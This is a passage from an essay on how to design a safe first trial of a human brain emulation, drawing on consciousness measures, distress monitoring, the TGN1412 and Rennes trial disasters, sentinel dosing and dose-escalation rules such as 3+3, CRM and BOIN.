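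A computer then estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. For each location and moment, a statistical test gives a 1 if the activity clearly exceeded its level before the pulse and a 0 if it did not. The result is a large grid of ones and zeros. A compression algorithm, related to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid. Finally, researchers divide this count by roughly what they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of ones:

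PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of cells in the grid and *H* is −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), with *p* the share of cells that contain a 1. A very repetitive grid scores close to 0 and a random one close to 1.

The grid compresses well if the response stays near the coil, because most of the grid is empty, or if the whole cortex responds the same way, because the pattern is repetitive. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. In one sleeping volunteer, a stronger pulse turned a small local response into a wave across the cortex, but the scores were nearly the same, 0.21 and 0.23.

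Casali and colleagues found these ranges:

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Moderate sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep or general anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and described a dream on waking. The index can therefore detect consciousness in someone who is not moving or attending to the outside world.

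Larger tests have supported the index. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) examined 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error, although it had been chosen using the same people. The cutoff then identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) applied it to new patients in Moscow and identified 11 of 12.

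In both studies, some apparently unresponsive patients scored above the cutoff: 9 of 43 in the first and 4 of 11 in the second. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Sinitsyn and colleagues followed three of their four high-scoring patients for six months, and one began to show signs of awareness.

PCI's most important limitation for an emulation trial is that it does not measure suffering. Someone in agony and someone enjoying a daydream could both score 0.55. A high score is a reason to take signs of distress seriously, but the team would still need to look for them.

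### A simple model that scores as if it were awake

Validation in humans also does not show whether the index works on a computer model. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, built a model of the cortex from 998 nodes. Each node represents a small area and has three equations for the average activity of its excitatory cells, inhibitory cells and potassium channels. They linked the nodes according to a map of connections in human brains.

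The team ran the model with the software's default parameters and with parameters tuned to make it behave more like a waking brain, with a resting rhythm of about 12 cycles per second and complex responses to stimulation. They gave 27 nodes a two-millisecond pulse, repeated this 200 times and calculated PCI. The tuned model scored 0.54, close to the average of 0.55 for healthy people who are awake. The default model scored 0.39, which would be typical of a minimally conscious patient.

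Gaglioti and colleagues do not suggest that their model is conscious, and few people would. It has no brainstem, thalamus or individual neurons. If it is not conscious, both versions are false positives under the human cutoff.

There are some reasons not to dismiss the index on this evidence. The team calculated PCI from each node's voltage, whereas clinicians reconstruct activity from the scalp, so 0.31 may be the wrong cutoff for the team's method. They did not compare the model directly with human recordings. They also used the complexity of the model's responses to guide its tuning, which makes the 0.54 less surprising but does not explain the default model's 0.39.

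The deeper problem is how researchers validated the index. The unconscious cases were all human brains that had once been conscious but were asleep, anaesthetised or badly injured. A perfect record at telling waking brains from sleeping ones doesn't show how often the index will be wrong about something that was never conscious.

PCI has had similar problems in other artificial systems. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports a version of PCI calculated for artificial agents. Agents scored lower when given a "workspace", a component that shares information across the system and that one prominent theory associates with consciousness. One possible reason is that simpler agents can behave erratically, which makes their activity look complex, especially when the disturbance pushes them into situations they had not learned to handle. The study suggests comparing complexity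 between trials where the agent succeeds and trials where it fails. Doing this with an emulation would again raise the problem of relying on behaviour.

Emulation also allows a shortcut that could make false positives worse. At the spacing that Sinitsyn and colleagues used, 200 pulses take about seven minutes, which is most of a ten-minute run. Engineers could instead start two brief branches from one snapshot, send a pulse to only one of them and subtract the other's activity. But if the model is chaotic, even a trivial disturbance would soon make the branches differ irregularly everywhere. The difference would look complex whether or not it reflected meaningful communication between brain regions. Repeating the pulse 200 times lets researchers remove such irregularities.

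False positives could also arise because the model lacks a biological mechanism. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity* links the low scores of patients in a vegetative state to brief silences in the cortex after each pulse, which cut short the chain of responses. In these patients, complexity stopped growing after about 197 milliseconds, compared with 272 in healthy people. A model that could not produce such silences might score high even in a state corresponding to deep sleep.

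The team should therefore set its own reference points before the subject wakes. It could calculate PCI while the emulation is under deep simulated anaesthesia, and again for a version of the model with scrambled connections. If either scored as high as a waking person, a high score after the subject woke would be almost no evidence of consciousness. A low score would need just as much caution, because a team that wrongly concluded the subject was not conscious might stop looking for distress.

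### How often a monitor would miss distress

A team would probably combine several of these signs in a monitoring program that raises an alarm. Two figures describe how well such a monitor works: its sensitivity, the share of distressed subjects it detects, and its false-alarm rate, the share of calm subjects for whom it raises an alarm.

Suppose that severe distress occurs in 10% of runs, and that the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. All three figures are invented. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would involve severe distress. The monitor would detect 90 of these and miss 10. Of the 900 calm runs, it would wrongly flag 45 and stay silent during 855. The chance that a subject was distressed even though no alarm sounded is therefore

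10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

An alarm would be right in 90 cases out of 135, or two times in three.

These results depend heavily on the monitor's sensitivity. If it were only 38%, the share of responsive patients whom the brain tests detected in Bodien and colleagues' study, the monitor would miss 62 of the 100 distressed subjects. When it raised no alarm, the chance of severe distress would still be 6.8%, not much lower than the 10% that the team started with. Over ten runs with the same risk, the monitor would have about a 47% chance of missing at least one distressed subject, compared with 10% for the more sensitive monitor.

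Checking more often has limited benefit. Ten checks per run, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of calm runs if the errors were independent. Misses are less likely to be independent, because whatever hides distress at one check will often hide it at the next. If half of the better monitor's misses came from kinds of distress it could never detect, it would overlook 5% of distressed subjects however many times it checked.

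Nobody could know the monitor's sensitivity before the first run, because measuring it requires subjects known to be distressed. Later, a subject might agree to have the pain block lifted and hold a simulated hand in iced water while the team checked whether the monitor raised an alarm. This would test the monitor only on mild pain that the subject had chosen and could end. The monitor might be much less sensitive to panic or delirium, so the protocol should assume a lower sensitivity than the team measured.

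## The first run: starting dose, sentinel and staggered starts

Monitoring may miss distress, so the main protection for the first subject is a short run, and the main protection for later subjects is a delayed start. Phase 1 trials have rules for both, many of which regulators wrote or tightened after trial disasters in London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016.

### How investigators choose a first dose

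For most drugs, the calculation begins with animals. Investigators test a range of doses and find the NOAEL, the highest dose at which they see no harm. Jennifer Sims of the drug company AstraZeneca, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, lists the steps that American guidance then recommends. Investigators convert the NOAEL into a human equivalent, usually by scaling it to body surface area. They take the figure from the most suitable species, which by default is the one that gives the lowest dose, and divide it by a safety factor of at least ten:

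highest starting dose = human equivalent of the NOAEL / safety factor

Sims asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think is safe when they could start with the lowest dose they think is active, called the MABEL. Investigators estimate the MABEL largely from experiments on human cells, which show how tightly the drug binds to its target and at what concentration the cells begin to respond.

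In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in people, the European Medicines Agency asks investigators to consider both figures. It also tells them to compare exposures, such as concentrations in the blood, because the same dose can produce different exposures in a monkey and a person. It says healthy volunteers should start below the exposure at which the drug is likely to have its intended effect, unless there is a strong scientific reason to go higher.

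The guideline sets no fixed safety factor, so investigators have to choose one and defend it. They need a larger one if the drug is the first of its kind, if its effects are long-lasting or irreversible, or if a small increase in dose produces a much larger effect. They also have reason to choose a larger one if they are unsure whether the animals respond as people do or whether staff could spot harm early.

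### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a cancer of the immune system. It bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct immune responses. T cells normally also need a signal from another receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. In animals, it mostly seemed to multiply the T cells that restrain the immune system.

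Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg every week for four weeks, and TeGenero took this dose as the NOAEL. The human equivalent was 16 mg/kg. The default safety factor of 10 would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men received infusions at a private trials unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six got the drug and two got salt water. Staff started a new infusion every ten minutes from 8 o'clock, and each took three to six minutes. The last man to get the drug received it at 9 o'clock.

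Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Five of the six men developed severe headaches, typically about an hour after their infusion, and all six had back pain soon afterwards. They became restless, and many vomited or had diarrhoea. Their T cells were releasing huge quantities of cytokines, the chemicals that immune cells use to signal to each other. After about four hours their blood pressure fell, and their temperatures rose to between 39.5 and 40 degrees. Within eight hours, the typical count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had dropped by 97%.

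Staff at the trials unit gave the first steroids about five and a half hours after the infusions. At 12 hours one man could no longer get enough oxygen and went onto a ventilator. The hospital moved the other five into intensive care at about 16 hours, fearing they would deteriorate in the same way. All six needed dialysis, and a second man also needed a ventilator. Everyone survived. The most seriously ill man spent 21 days in intensive care and lost patches of tissue on his fingers and toes.

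Attarwala (2010) writes in *TGN1412* that the first man was already ill when the last received the drug. This is only just possible, because the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion and the first and last infusions of the drug were 60 minutes apart. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would almost certainly have spared the other five.

#### Why the animal results misled

TeGenero chose monkeys because TGN1412 bound to their CD28 about as strongly as it did to the human version. Immunologists later found that effector memory T cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. These cells were probably the source of the cytokines, so the drug could be safe in monkeys at any dose and still be dangerous in people.

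There had been some warning. Cytokines had risen modestly in the treated monkeys, and one of the lessons Attarwala lists is to take such small effects more seriously. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on TeGenero's notepaper, that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not zero.

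Sims worked out what the MABEL would have been. At 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram man receives 7 milligrams. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration *C* of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of the available receptors at a concentration *K* of 1.88, so the share it occupies is roughly

*C* / (*C* + *K*) = 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 91%

For a drug that switches a receptor on, Sims prefers a first dose that occupies less than 10% of the receptors. A hundredth of the dose would have occupied about 9%.

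| Method | Starting dose (mg per kg) |
|---|---|
| NOAEL, safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| NOAEL, safety factor of 160 (the dose the men got) | 0.1 |
| Lowest concentration that made human T cells multiply | about 0.003 |
| 10% of receptors occupied | about 0.001 |

The figure for T cells comes from the mouse antibody that TeGenero developed into TGN1412, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength. The occupancy figure is also uncertain. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports laboratory measurements of 45% to 80% at the dose the men received. Both the occupancy figure and these measurements are still far above 10%. TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to get from the monkey results to the lowest dose in the table.

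#### What the reviews recommended

The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that a spokesperson for the British regulator at first defended the timing, saying that dosing everyone within two hours had seemed reasonable because the safety margin was so large. The short gap between volunteers was therefore acceptable only if the starting dose was right, so one wrong assumption about monkeys undermined both the dose and the spacing as safeguards.

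The government asked a group of experts under Gordon Duff to recommend changes, and Pincock's *Phase I trials need improvement* summarises the 22 recommendations in the group's interim report. For new and possibly risky drugs, the group recommended giving the first dose to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop. Neil Williams of the University of Bristol told Pincock that this could mean weeks between volunteers for some harms and much less for acute ones. The group also recommended basing the dose on more than the level that appears harmless in animals. PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I* notes that the group endorsed the MABEL.

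The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to state and justify a "proper interval" between dosing one person and the next. The TGN1412 protocol had a 14-day wait between groups, but the interval within each group was ten minutes, for practical reasons according to the volunteers' information sheet. If harm takes *T* minutes to appear and staff treat one person every *s* minutes, they will treat 1 + *T*/*s* people, rounded down, before anyone sees a problem. With *T* at 60 and *s* at 10, that is seven people, which in this trial meant all six men on the drug and one on placebo.

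The society also asked investigators to state in their protocols when laboratory results would be available. Staff had sent the men's blood to an outside laboratory, so the results came too late to help the doctors treating them.

### A starting length for the first run

An emulation team could do both calculations with subjective time as the exposure, as in this example with invented inputs. If animal emulations have shown no distress in runs of up to ten subjective hours, a tenfold safety factor gives a first human run of one subjective hour. If organised brain activity first appears two seconds into a run, a start based on the MABEL must be shorter than that. A tenfold margin would make it 0.2 seconds, which is 18,000 times shorter than the one-hour run.

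The one-hour figure doesn't convert the animal's hours into a human equivalent, because the team has no way to do so. Body surface area is irrelevant, and there is no established substitute. Most of the European guideline's reasons for a larger safety factor also apply. A human emulation would be the first of its kind, learning could make its errors permanent, and staff might not recognise distress. The factor of 160 that TeGenero used would shorten the run to 3 minutes 45 seconds, and the factor of 16,000 that it needed would shorten it to 2.25 seconds.

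The two-second figure would need its own evidence. For TGN1412, the equivalent evidence came from human cells in a dish. An emulation team could run isolated circuits from the donor's own model and time how long they take to settle into organised patterns, though a whole brain might organise itself faster than its parts. The choice of pattern also matters, because a few neurons firing together within milliseconds is a biological effect but probably not one anybody could feel.

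The lower start is clearly the better choice. Drug developers have a reason not to start too low, since each extra step takes another group of volunteers and more weeks of work, and sick patients may get a dose too low to help them. An extra emulation run of 0.2 seconds would hardly burden the subject, but it would show little beyond whether the software loads, the simulated voltages stay within normal limits and the automatic stop works. Sims points out that even after a safe start, the rising doses must eventually reach the range where the drug acts. With an emulation, the dangerous first dose is the first run long enough for it to have experiences, and success at 0.2 seconds is no evidence that this run will go well.

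If the team starts the emulation under simulated anaesthesia, it should begin counting when it starts to lift the anaesthetic. The time before that needs its own limit, because the anaesthesia might not work.

The European guideline suggests giving a drug by slow infusion instead of a single injection, so that staff can stop partway through. A run can also be stopped partway through. As a further precaution, Sims mentions splitting a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. The team could similarly split a one-minute run into parts of 6, 18 and 36 seconds, pausing after each to examine the recordings. The subject would still have lived through a minute by the end, but the team could stop after six seconds if something was wrong.

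### What animal emulations can predict

Animal emulations are good for finding faults that do not depend on the species. They can show whether the time step causes seizure-like activity, whether synapses drift as the model learns, whether the simulated lungs and blood send sensible signals, and whether the team can halt a run within a second. If a mouse emulation freezes or tries to flee, the software might also frighten a person.

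These results carry over only if the human run uses the same software. The European guideline similarly requires drug makers to run their animal tests on material representative of what people will get. A team that validated its mouse emulations on one version of the simulator and then rewrote the simulator for a human brain would have to repeat at least some of the animal work.

Animal emulations are a poor guide to harms that depend on human abilities. A mouse cannot learn that its donor has died, wonder whether it is the same individual or dread being switched off. Ten calm hours in a mouse emulation are therefore as little evidence about these harms as the monkey tests were about a reaction in cells the monkeys didn't have. A larger safety factor would not solve this, since a person could grasp the situation within the first minute. The team could learn more by asking donors beforehand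 how they expect to feel, and could prepare what to tell the subject on waking.

The NOAEL also depends on how many animals the team has tested. If one mouse emulation in ten became severely distressed within ten hours, ten runs would still show no severe distress 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Thirty runs would reduce this to 4%, but they would have to come from 30 different mice, because 30 branches of one mouse would reveal little about other mice. The team might also observe no distress because it does not know what a distressed mouse emulation looks like.

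### Sentinels and the interval between subjects

A sentinel is the first person to get a new dose level, whom staff observe before treating anyone else at that level. Under the European guideline, every group should have one unless investigators can justify omitting it. A second person may take a placebo at the same time, which helps keep staff and volunteers from knowing who has had the drug. After the observation period, the investigators review all their data on the sentinel before they dose the rest. *Randomised controlled phase I trial of a SARS‐CoV‐2 monoclonal antibody* is a recent example, in which one person on the antibody and one on placebo went before the other six in each group of eight.

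The length of the wait depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how long its effects last and how uncertain the investigators are. The next group must also wait until the investigators have reviewed the previous group's results. The guideline warns that a decision based on 48 hours of data can miss a serious reaction on the seventh day, so each review should include late results from all earlier groups.

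Nothing further happens to an emulated subject while a run is paused, so the team can take a month to analyse 0.2 seconds of activity. The doctors at Northwick Park lacked this advantage, because the men got worse while blood results were pending. An emulation team therefore has no excuse for continuing a run before it has the results from the last part.

The lack of a placebo is a disadvantage, because the team cannot compare a running emulation with one that is not running. The Royal Statistical Society used the TGN1412 trial to show how much investigators rely on outside knowledge. The six men given the drug fell ill and the two given placebo did not. If the drug had been harmless, the chance that the two healthy men would be exactly the two on placebo was 1 in 28, or 3.6%. That alone is fairly modest evidence, yet nobody doubted that the drug was to blame, because healthy men given salt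 water do not develop organ failure and all six fell ill so soon after their infusions. But nobody knows how often a sound emulation would panic in its first minute, so if the sentinel panicked, the team would have to work out the cause from the timing and the recordings.

### BIA 10-2474 and repeated doses

A sentinel offers less protection when harm builds up over several doses, as it did in Rennes. The French company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. In January 2016 six healthy volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day.

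On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man fell ill and went to hospital. Staff gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning. The first man's condition worsened quickly, and he died a week later. All six were hospitalised, and *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that four of the survivors had brain damage. French inspectors later criticised Biotrial for not finding out how ill the first man was before continuing, and for not telling the others. The extra dose may not have caused their injuries, since they had already taken five, but postponing it would have had little downside.

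The French medicines agency, ANSM, asked a committee of specialists to investigate. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) found that, as with TGN1412, animals had been a poor guide to the drug's strength in people. Bial's animal data implied that people would need 10 to 40 milligrams to block the enzyme completely, but 5 milligrams blocked almost all of it in the volunteers. The final group was therefore taking ten times the dose needed for the drug's intended effect.

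The surplus drug could act on other targets. BIA 10-2474 began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, whereas a similar Pfizer drug did so at about 14,000 times. The committee concluded that the harm went beyond the effects of blocking FAAH. *The Rennes Disaster* (2017) attributes the harm to cumulative toxicity. The first man to fall ill had taken 250 milligrams in five days by then, while volunteers in the previous group had each taken 200 milligrams over ten days.

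Blood levels were also a poor guide to how long the drug acted. FAAH had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, although the drug had almost disappeared from the blood by then. Volunteers on daily doses therefore took each new dose while the previous one was still working.

A sentinel who started one day early would not have helped much, because the others would have had four doses by the evening he fell ill. He would have had to start at least five days before them to protect them fully. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, after this trial, and the new version calls for sentinels in repeated-dose groups as well as single-dose ones. It also suggests monitoring people until an affected enzyme has recovered, and it requires investigators to tell participants about a serious reaction before their next dose.

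Continuing an emulation from its last stored state is the equivalent of repeated dosing. Ten one-hour runs that each restart from the original snapshot are ten single doses, and no errors carry over from one to the next. If each run instead picks up where the last stopped, one subject runs for ten hours in total, and any harmful learning accumulates. Good results from restarted runs would be weak evidence that continued runs are safe, just as the safe single doses in Rennes were weak evidence about repeated doses. If one subject becomes seriously distressed, the team should pause every other run on the same software until it knows why.

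### Gene therapy, where nobody can withdraw the dose

Biotrial could stop giving BIA 10-2474, but doctors usually cannot remove a gene once a virus has delivered it into a patient's cells. In a French trial that began in 1999, doctors used a virus to insert a working gene into the bone marrow cells of boys born without a functioning immune system. The treatment gave most of them one. Between two and a half and six years later, four of the boys developed leukaemia, and one of the four died. The leukaemia arose because the virus had placed the gene where it switched on genes that promote cancer.

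The European guideline does not cover gene therapies, although it says that some of its principles may apply to them. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2015 guidance on early trials of cell and gene therapies recommends gaps between patients and between groups, long enough to reveal harms that appear soon after treatment. With four-week gaps, treating six patients takes 20 weeks. No practical gap would have revealed the leukaemias in time, so the agency also recommends following patients for up to 15 years if the virus inserts itself into their DNA.

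The hepatitis B drug fialuridine shows that an ordinary pill can also keep doing harm after patients stop taking it. Attarwala reports that 43 people took it for two or four weeks with no obvious liver damage. In a later trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the thirteenth week. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but it had already become part of the patients' DNA, and more of them became seriously ill. Five died, and two survived only because they got liver transplants.

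An emulation is easier to stop than any of these treatments, and the team can go back to the snapshot from before the run. But going back starts another branch and does not undo what happened to the subject that was harmed. If that subject continues, it will keep whatever it has learned, including any fear. For that subject, the run is as irreversible as a gene therapy, which is a reason to leave a gap between individual subjects as well as between groups.

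### Following up an emulation

Delayed harm can show up only while the emulation is running, so follow-up requires further exposure. To follow up a one-hour run for 14 subjective days, the team would have to run the emulation for another 336 hours, bringing total exposure to 337 times the intended dose.

The team therefore cannot combine a short first run with a long follow-up. Comparing snapshots helps only with changes the team knows how to interpret. The team could also follow animal emulations for much longer to learn how late the common faults appear. Some delayed harms from the first hour will appear only when a later run lasts long enough, and the team may then be unable to tell whether the first hour or the most recent one caused them.

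A practical approach is to run one subject, the sentinel, ahead of the others. Researchers extend the sentinel's run in small steps while the others stay paused well behind it. In the sentinel's hundredth hour, researchers can then check for delayed effects of its first hour, before the others have been exposed to either. This puts most of the unknown risk on the sentinel, who would have to agree to it, as sentinels in drug trials do.

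The faster an emulation runs, the less laboratory time the lead takes. The table assumes that each subject has a lead of 14 subjective days over the next.

| Speed factor | One 14-day lead | Six subjects, five leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 14 days | 70 days |
| 0.1 | 140 days | 700 days |
| 0.01 | 1,400 days | 7,000 days (about 19 years) |

The cerebellum model on the K supercomputer ran 578 times slower than real time. At that speed, a single lead would take 22 years, and a team would be under strong pressure to shorten the lead or skip it. Running at ten times real speed would remove that pressure, but a distressed subject would experience a longer wait for help, so real speed is again a reasonable compromise. The European guideline says that investigators should not trade safety for speed or convenience, and 70 days is not long for the first trial of its kind.

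### Faults that every subject shares

People differ in how they respond to most drugs, so the next volunteer can fall ill even if the sentinel was fine. TGN1412 was unusual in affecting all six men in much the same way. Emulations would often react alike too, because they would share a simulator, a time step and a type of virtual body, so one programming error could harm all of them.

This makes simultaneous starts more dangerous and sentinels more useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of six subjects has a 10% risk of severe distress. If all six start together, the expected number harmed is 0.6, whether the risks are independent or come from one shared fault. If one subject goes first and the team stops when that subject is distressed, the expected number harmed depends on the source of the risk. With independent risks it falls only to 0.55, because the sentinel's outcome doesn't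 help predict the others'. With a shared fault it falls to 0.1, because the team stops before the fault can harm anyone else.

This benefit depends on the team noticing the sentinel's distress. If the monitor detects 90% of severe distress, the expected number of subjects harmed under a shared fault is 0.15. If it detects only 38%, the expected number is 0.41, because the other five subjects usually start before anyone realises that the sentinel is suffering.

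Some shared faults appear only after a fixed time. A program that counts its steps in a common 32-bit format can count only to 2,147,483,647. At one step per simulated millisecond, it reaches that limit after 24.9 subjective days. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a similar counter could shut down the electrical power of a Boeing 787 that had been left on for 248 days. Emulations with this error would all pass a 14-day observation window and then fail at the same subjective age, so subjects that started together would fail at once. The sentinel should therefore stay ahead of the other subjects for as long as the runs continue.

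A sentinel's result applies only to the software it ran on. If engineers change the simulator, the time step or the hardware, even to fix a fault, the next run needs a new sentinel and a short start. A new donor calls for similar caution, because a sentinel from one person's brain tests the shared software but not the next person's memories or fears. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the Duff group similarly advised extra care whenever a potentially high-risk medicine is given to a distinct new population, even if other people have already taken it.

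## Rules for moving to the next level

After the first subject completes a short run unharmed, someone has to decide whether the next run may be longer. Investigators in drug trials settle most of this in advance by listing the doses they may give and adopting a rule for whether to raise, keep or lower the dose based on how many people were harmed. The common rules all assume that harm rises with dose, so they could work for run length but not for fidelity, where harm may rise and then fall.

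### The 3+3 rule

Under the best-known rule, investigators treat three patients at a time. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, the escalation ends, and the investigators name the next lower dose as the maximum tolerated dose.

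Suppose each patient on a given dose has a probability *p* of a dose-limiting toxicity. All of the first three escape with probability (1 − *p*)³. Exactly one has a toxicity with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², since it could be any of the three, and the second three then all escape with probability (1 − *p*)³. So

P(moving up) = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

which is 91% when *p* is 0.1, 49% at 0.3 and 17% at 0.5. A dose that harms half the people who take it therefore passes about one time in six. The rule can hardly tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, because doses with these risks pass 99.9% and 97% of the time.

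Investigators who use the 3+3 rule do not choose a target toxicity rate. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology* (2016), Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues put the rate that 3+3 effectively targets at around 20%. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues warn in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (2019) that the true risk at the chosen dose is often far from what doctors would accept, partly because the rule uses only the results from the current dose.

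Under this rule, a trial of emulations that started with a 0.2-second run and doubled the length at each level would need 15 levels and at least 45 subjects, ideally from different donors, to reach 55 minutes. Even with that many subjects, the rule would let the team lengthen the run when one subject in six had panicked.

### Accelerated titration

Accelerated titration starts with one patient per dose. In its simplest form, each new patient gets the next higher dose until one has a dose-limiting toxicity. The trial then adds two patients at that dose and continues under the 3+3 rules. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs and found that 42% used some form of accelerated titration and 49% used 3+3.

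Testing a dose on one patient is a weak test, because a dose that harms 30% of people will pass 70% of the time. Investigators can partly compensate by reacting to milder harms. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin in which the first ten patients each took a higher dose than the one before, from 10 to 3,200 nanograms per kilogram. If any of them had experienced a moderate side effect, two more patients would have received the same dose before the trial went higher. None did, so the trial covered a 320-fold range with ten people.

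This suits the shortest emulation runs, which may contain no experience, and it would cut the number of subjects from 45 to 15. Once runs are long enough to contain experience, a team could copy the rViscumin trigger and add two more subjects at the same run length after a mild event, such as unease that passes within a minute.

The percentage increase in run length should also shrink as runs get longer. Many cancer trials double the dose at first, then raise it by 67%, 50%, 40% and finally 33%. Starting from one minute, this schedule takes 12 steps to pass an hour, compared with six if the length doubles each time. Smaller steps make particular sense for run length because only the minutes added to each run are new. Doubling a one-hour run adds an hour that no subject has been through, while a 33% step adds 20 minutes.

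### The continual reassessment method

Statisticians proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to learn from the results at every dose together. Investigators choose a target rate of toxicity and write down the rate they expect at each dose. They pick a formula for a curve through these guesses, with an adjustable number that raises or lowers the whole curve. Their prior is how plausible they find each value of that number before the trial. After each group of patients, they use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the values that best predicted the results. The next group gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

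This example update uses invented figures and a 20% target borrowed from cancer trials. A team plans runs of four lengths and expects dose-limiting events in 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% of them, from shortest to longest. To keep the arithmetic short, it considers only three curves, which it treats as equally plausible at the start. One uses the expected rates, the pessimistic one uses their square roots, and the optimistic one uses their squares.

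| Run length | Pessimistic | Expected | Optimistic | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 22% | 5% | 0.25% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 32% | 10% | 1% | 14% | 23% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 20% | 4% | 23% | 35% |
| 6 hours | 59% | 35% | 12% | 35% | 49% |

The team runs three subjects for ten minutes each, and one of them panics. The chance of exactly one event in three subjects is 44% on the pessimistic curve, 24% on the expected one and 3% on the optimistic one. Dividing each figure by their sum gives the curves new weights of 62%, 34% and 4%. The last column shows the average of the curves with these weights. The estimate for ten minutes is now closest to the target, so the next subjects would also run for ten minutes. A more cautious version of the method, which never picks a duration with an estimate above the target, would drop back to one minute. If nobody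 had panicked, the estimate for an hour would have fallen to 16% and the team could have moved up.

The model can recommend a large jump in dose from very little data. In a French trial of a leukaemia drug that Wheeler and colleagues describe, the first three patients took the lowest of five doses without harm. The model then recommended the highest dose, which was 12 times the lowest. The investigators refused and gave six times the lowest dose instead. Many trials now forbid skipping a dose level, and an emulation trial certainly should.

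The prior is a bigger difficulty for emulations. The leukaemia team based its expected rates on Chinese experience with a natural form of the drug. Nobody would have comparable experience to draw on for the first human emulation, and the averages in the last column would still be mostly guesswork after three subjects. It would be a mistake to let such a model speed up a trial, but it could reasonably serve as a second check that can hold back a move to the next level.

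### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) sets a lower and an upper boundary before the trial, so during it investigators only have to compare the share of patients harmed at the current dose with those two numbers. If the share is at or below the lower boundary, the next group gets the next higher dose. If it is above the upper boundary, the next group gets the next lower dose. Otherwise, the dose stays the same.

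The boundaries come from the target rate *φ* and two other rates: *φ*₁, which is low enough that the dose is probably too small, and *φ*₂, which is clearly too high. The usual choices are 0.6*φ* and 1.4*φ*. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the formulas that minimise the chance of a wrong move:

lower boundary = log[(1 − *φ*₁) / (1 − *φ*)] / log[*φ*(1 − *φ*₁) / (*φ*₁(1 − *φ*))]

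upper boundary = log[(1 − *φ*) / (1 − *φ*₂)] / log[*φ*₂(1 − *φ*) / (*φ*(1 − *φ*₂))]

For a 30% target toxicity rate, *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives cutoffs of 23.6% for raising the dose and 35.8% for lowering it. If one of six patients has a toxicity (17%), the next group gets a higher dose. If two do (33%), the dose stays the same, and if three do (50%), the next group gets a lower dose.

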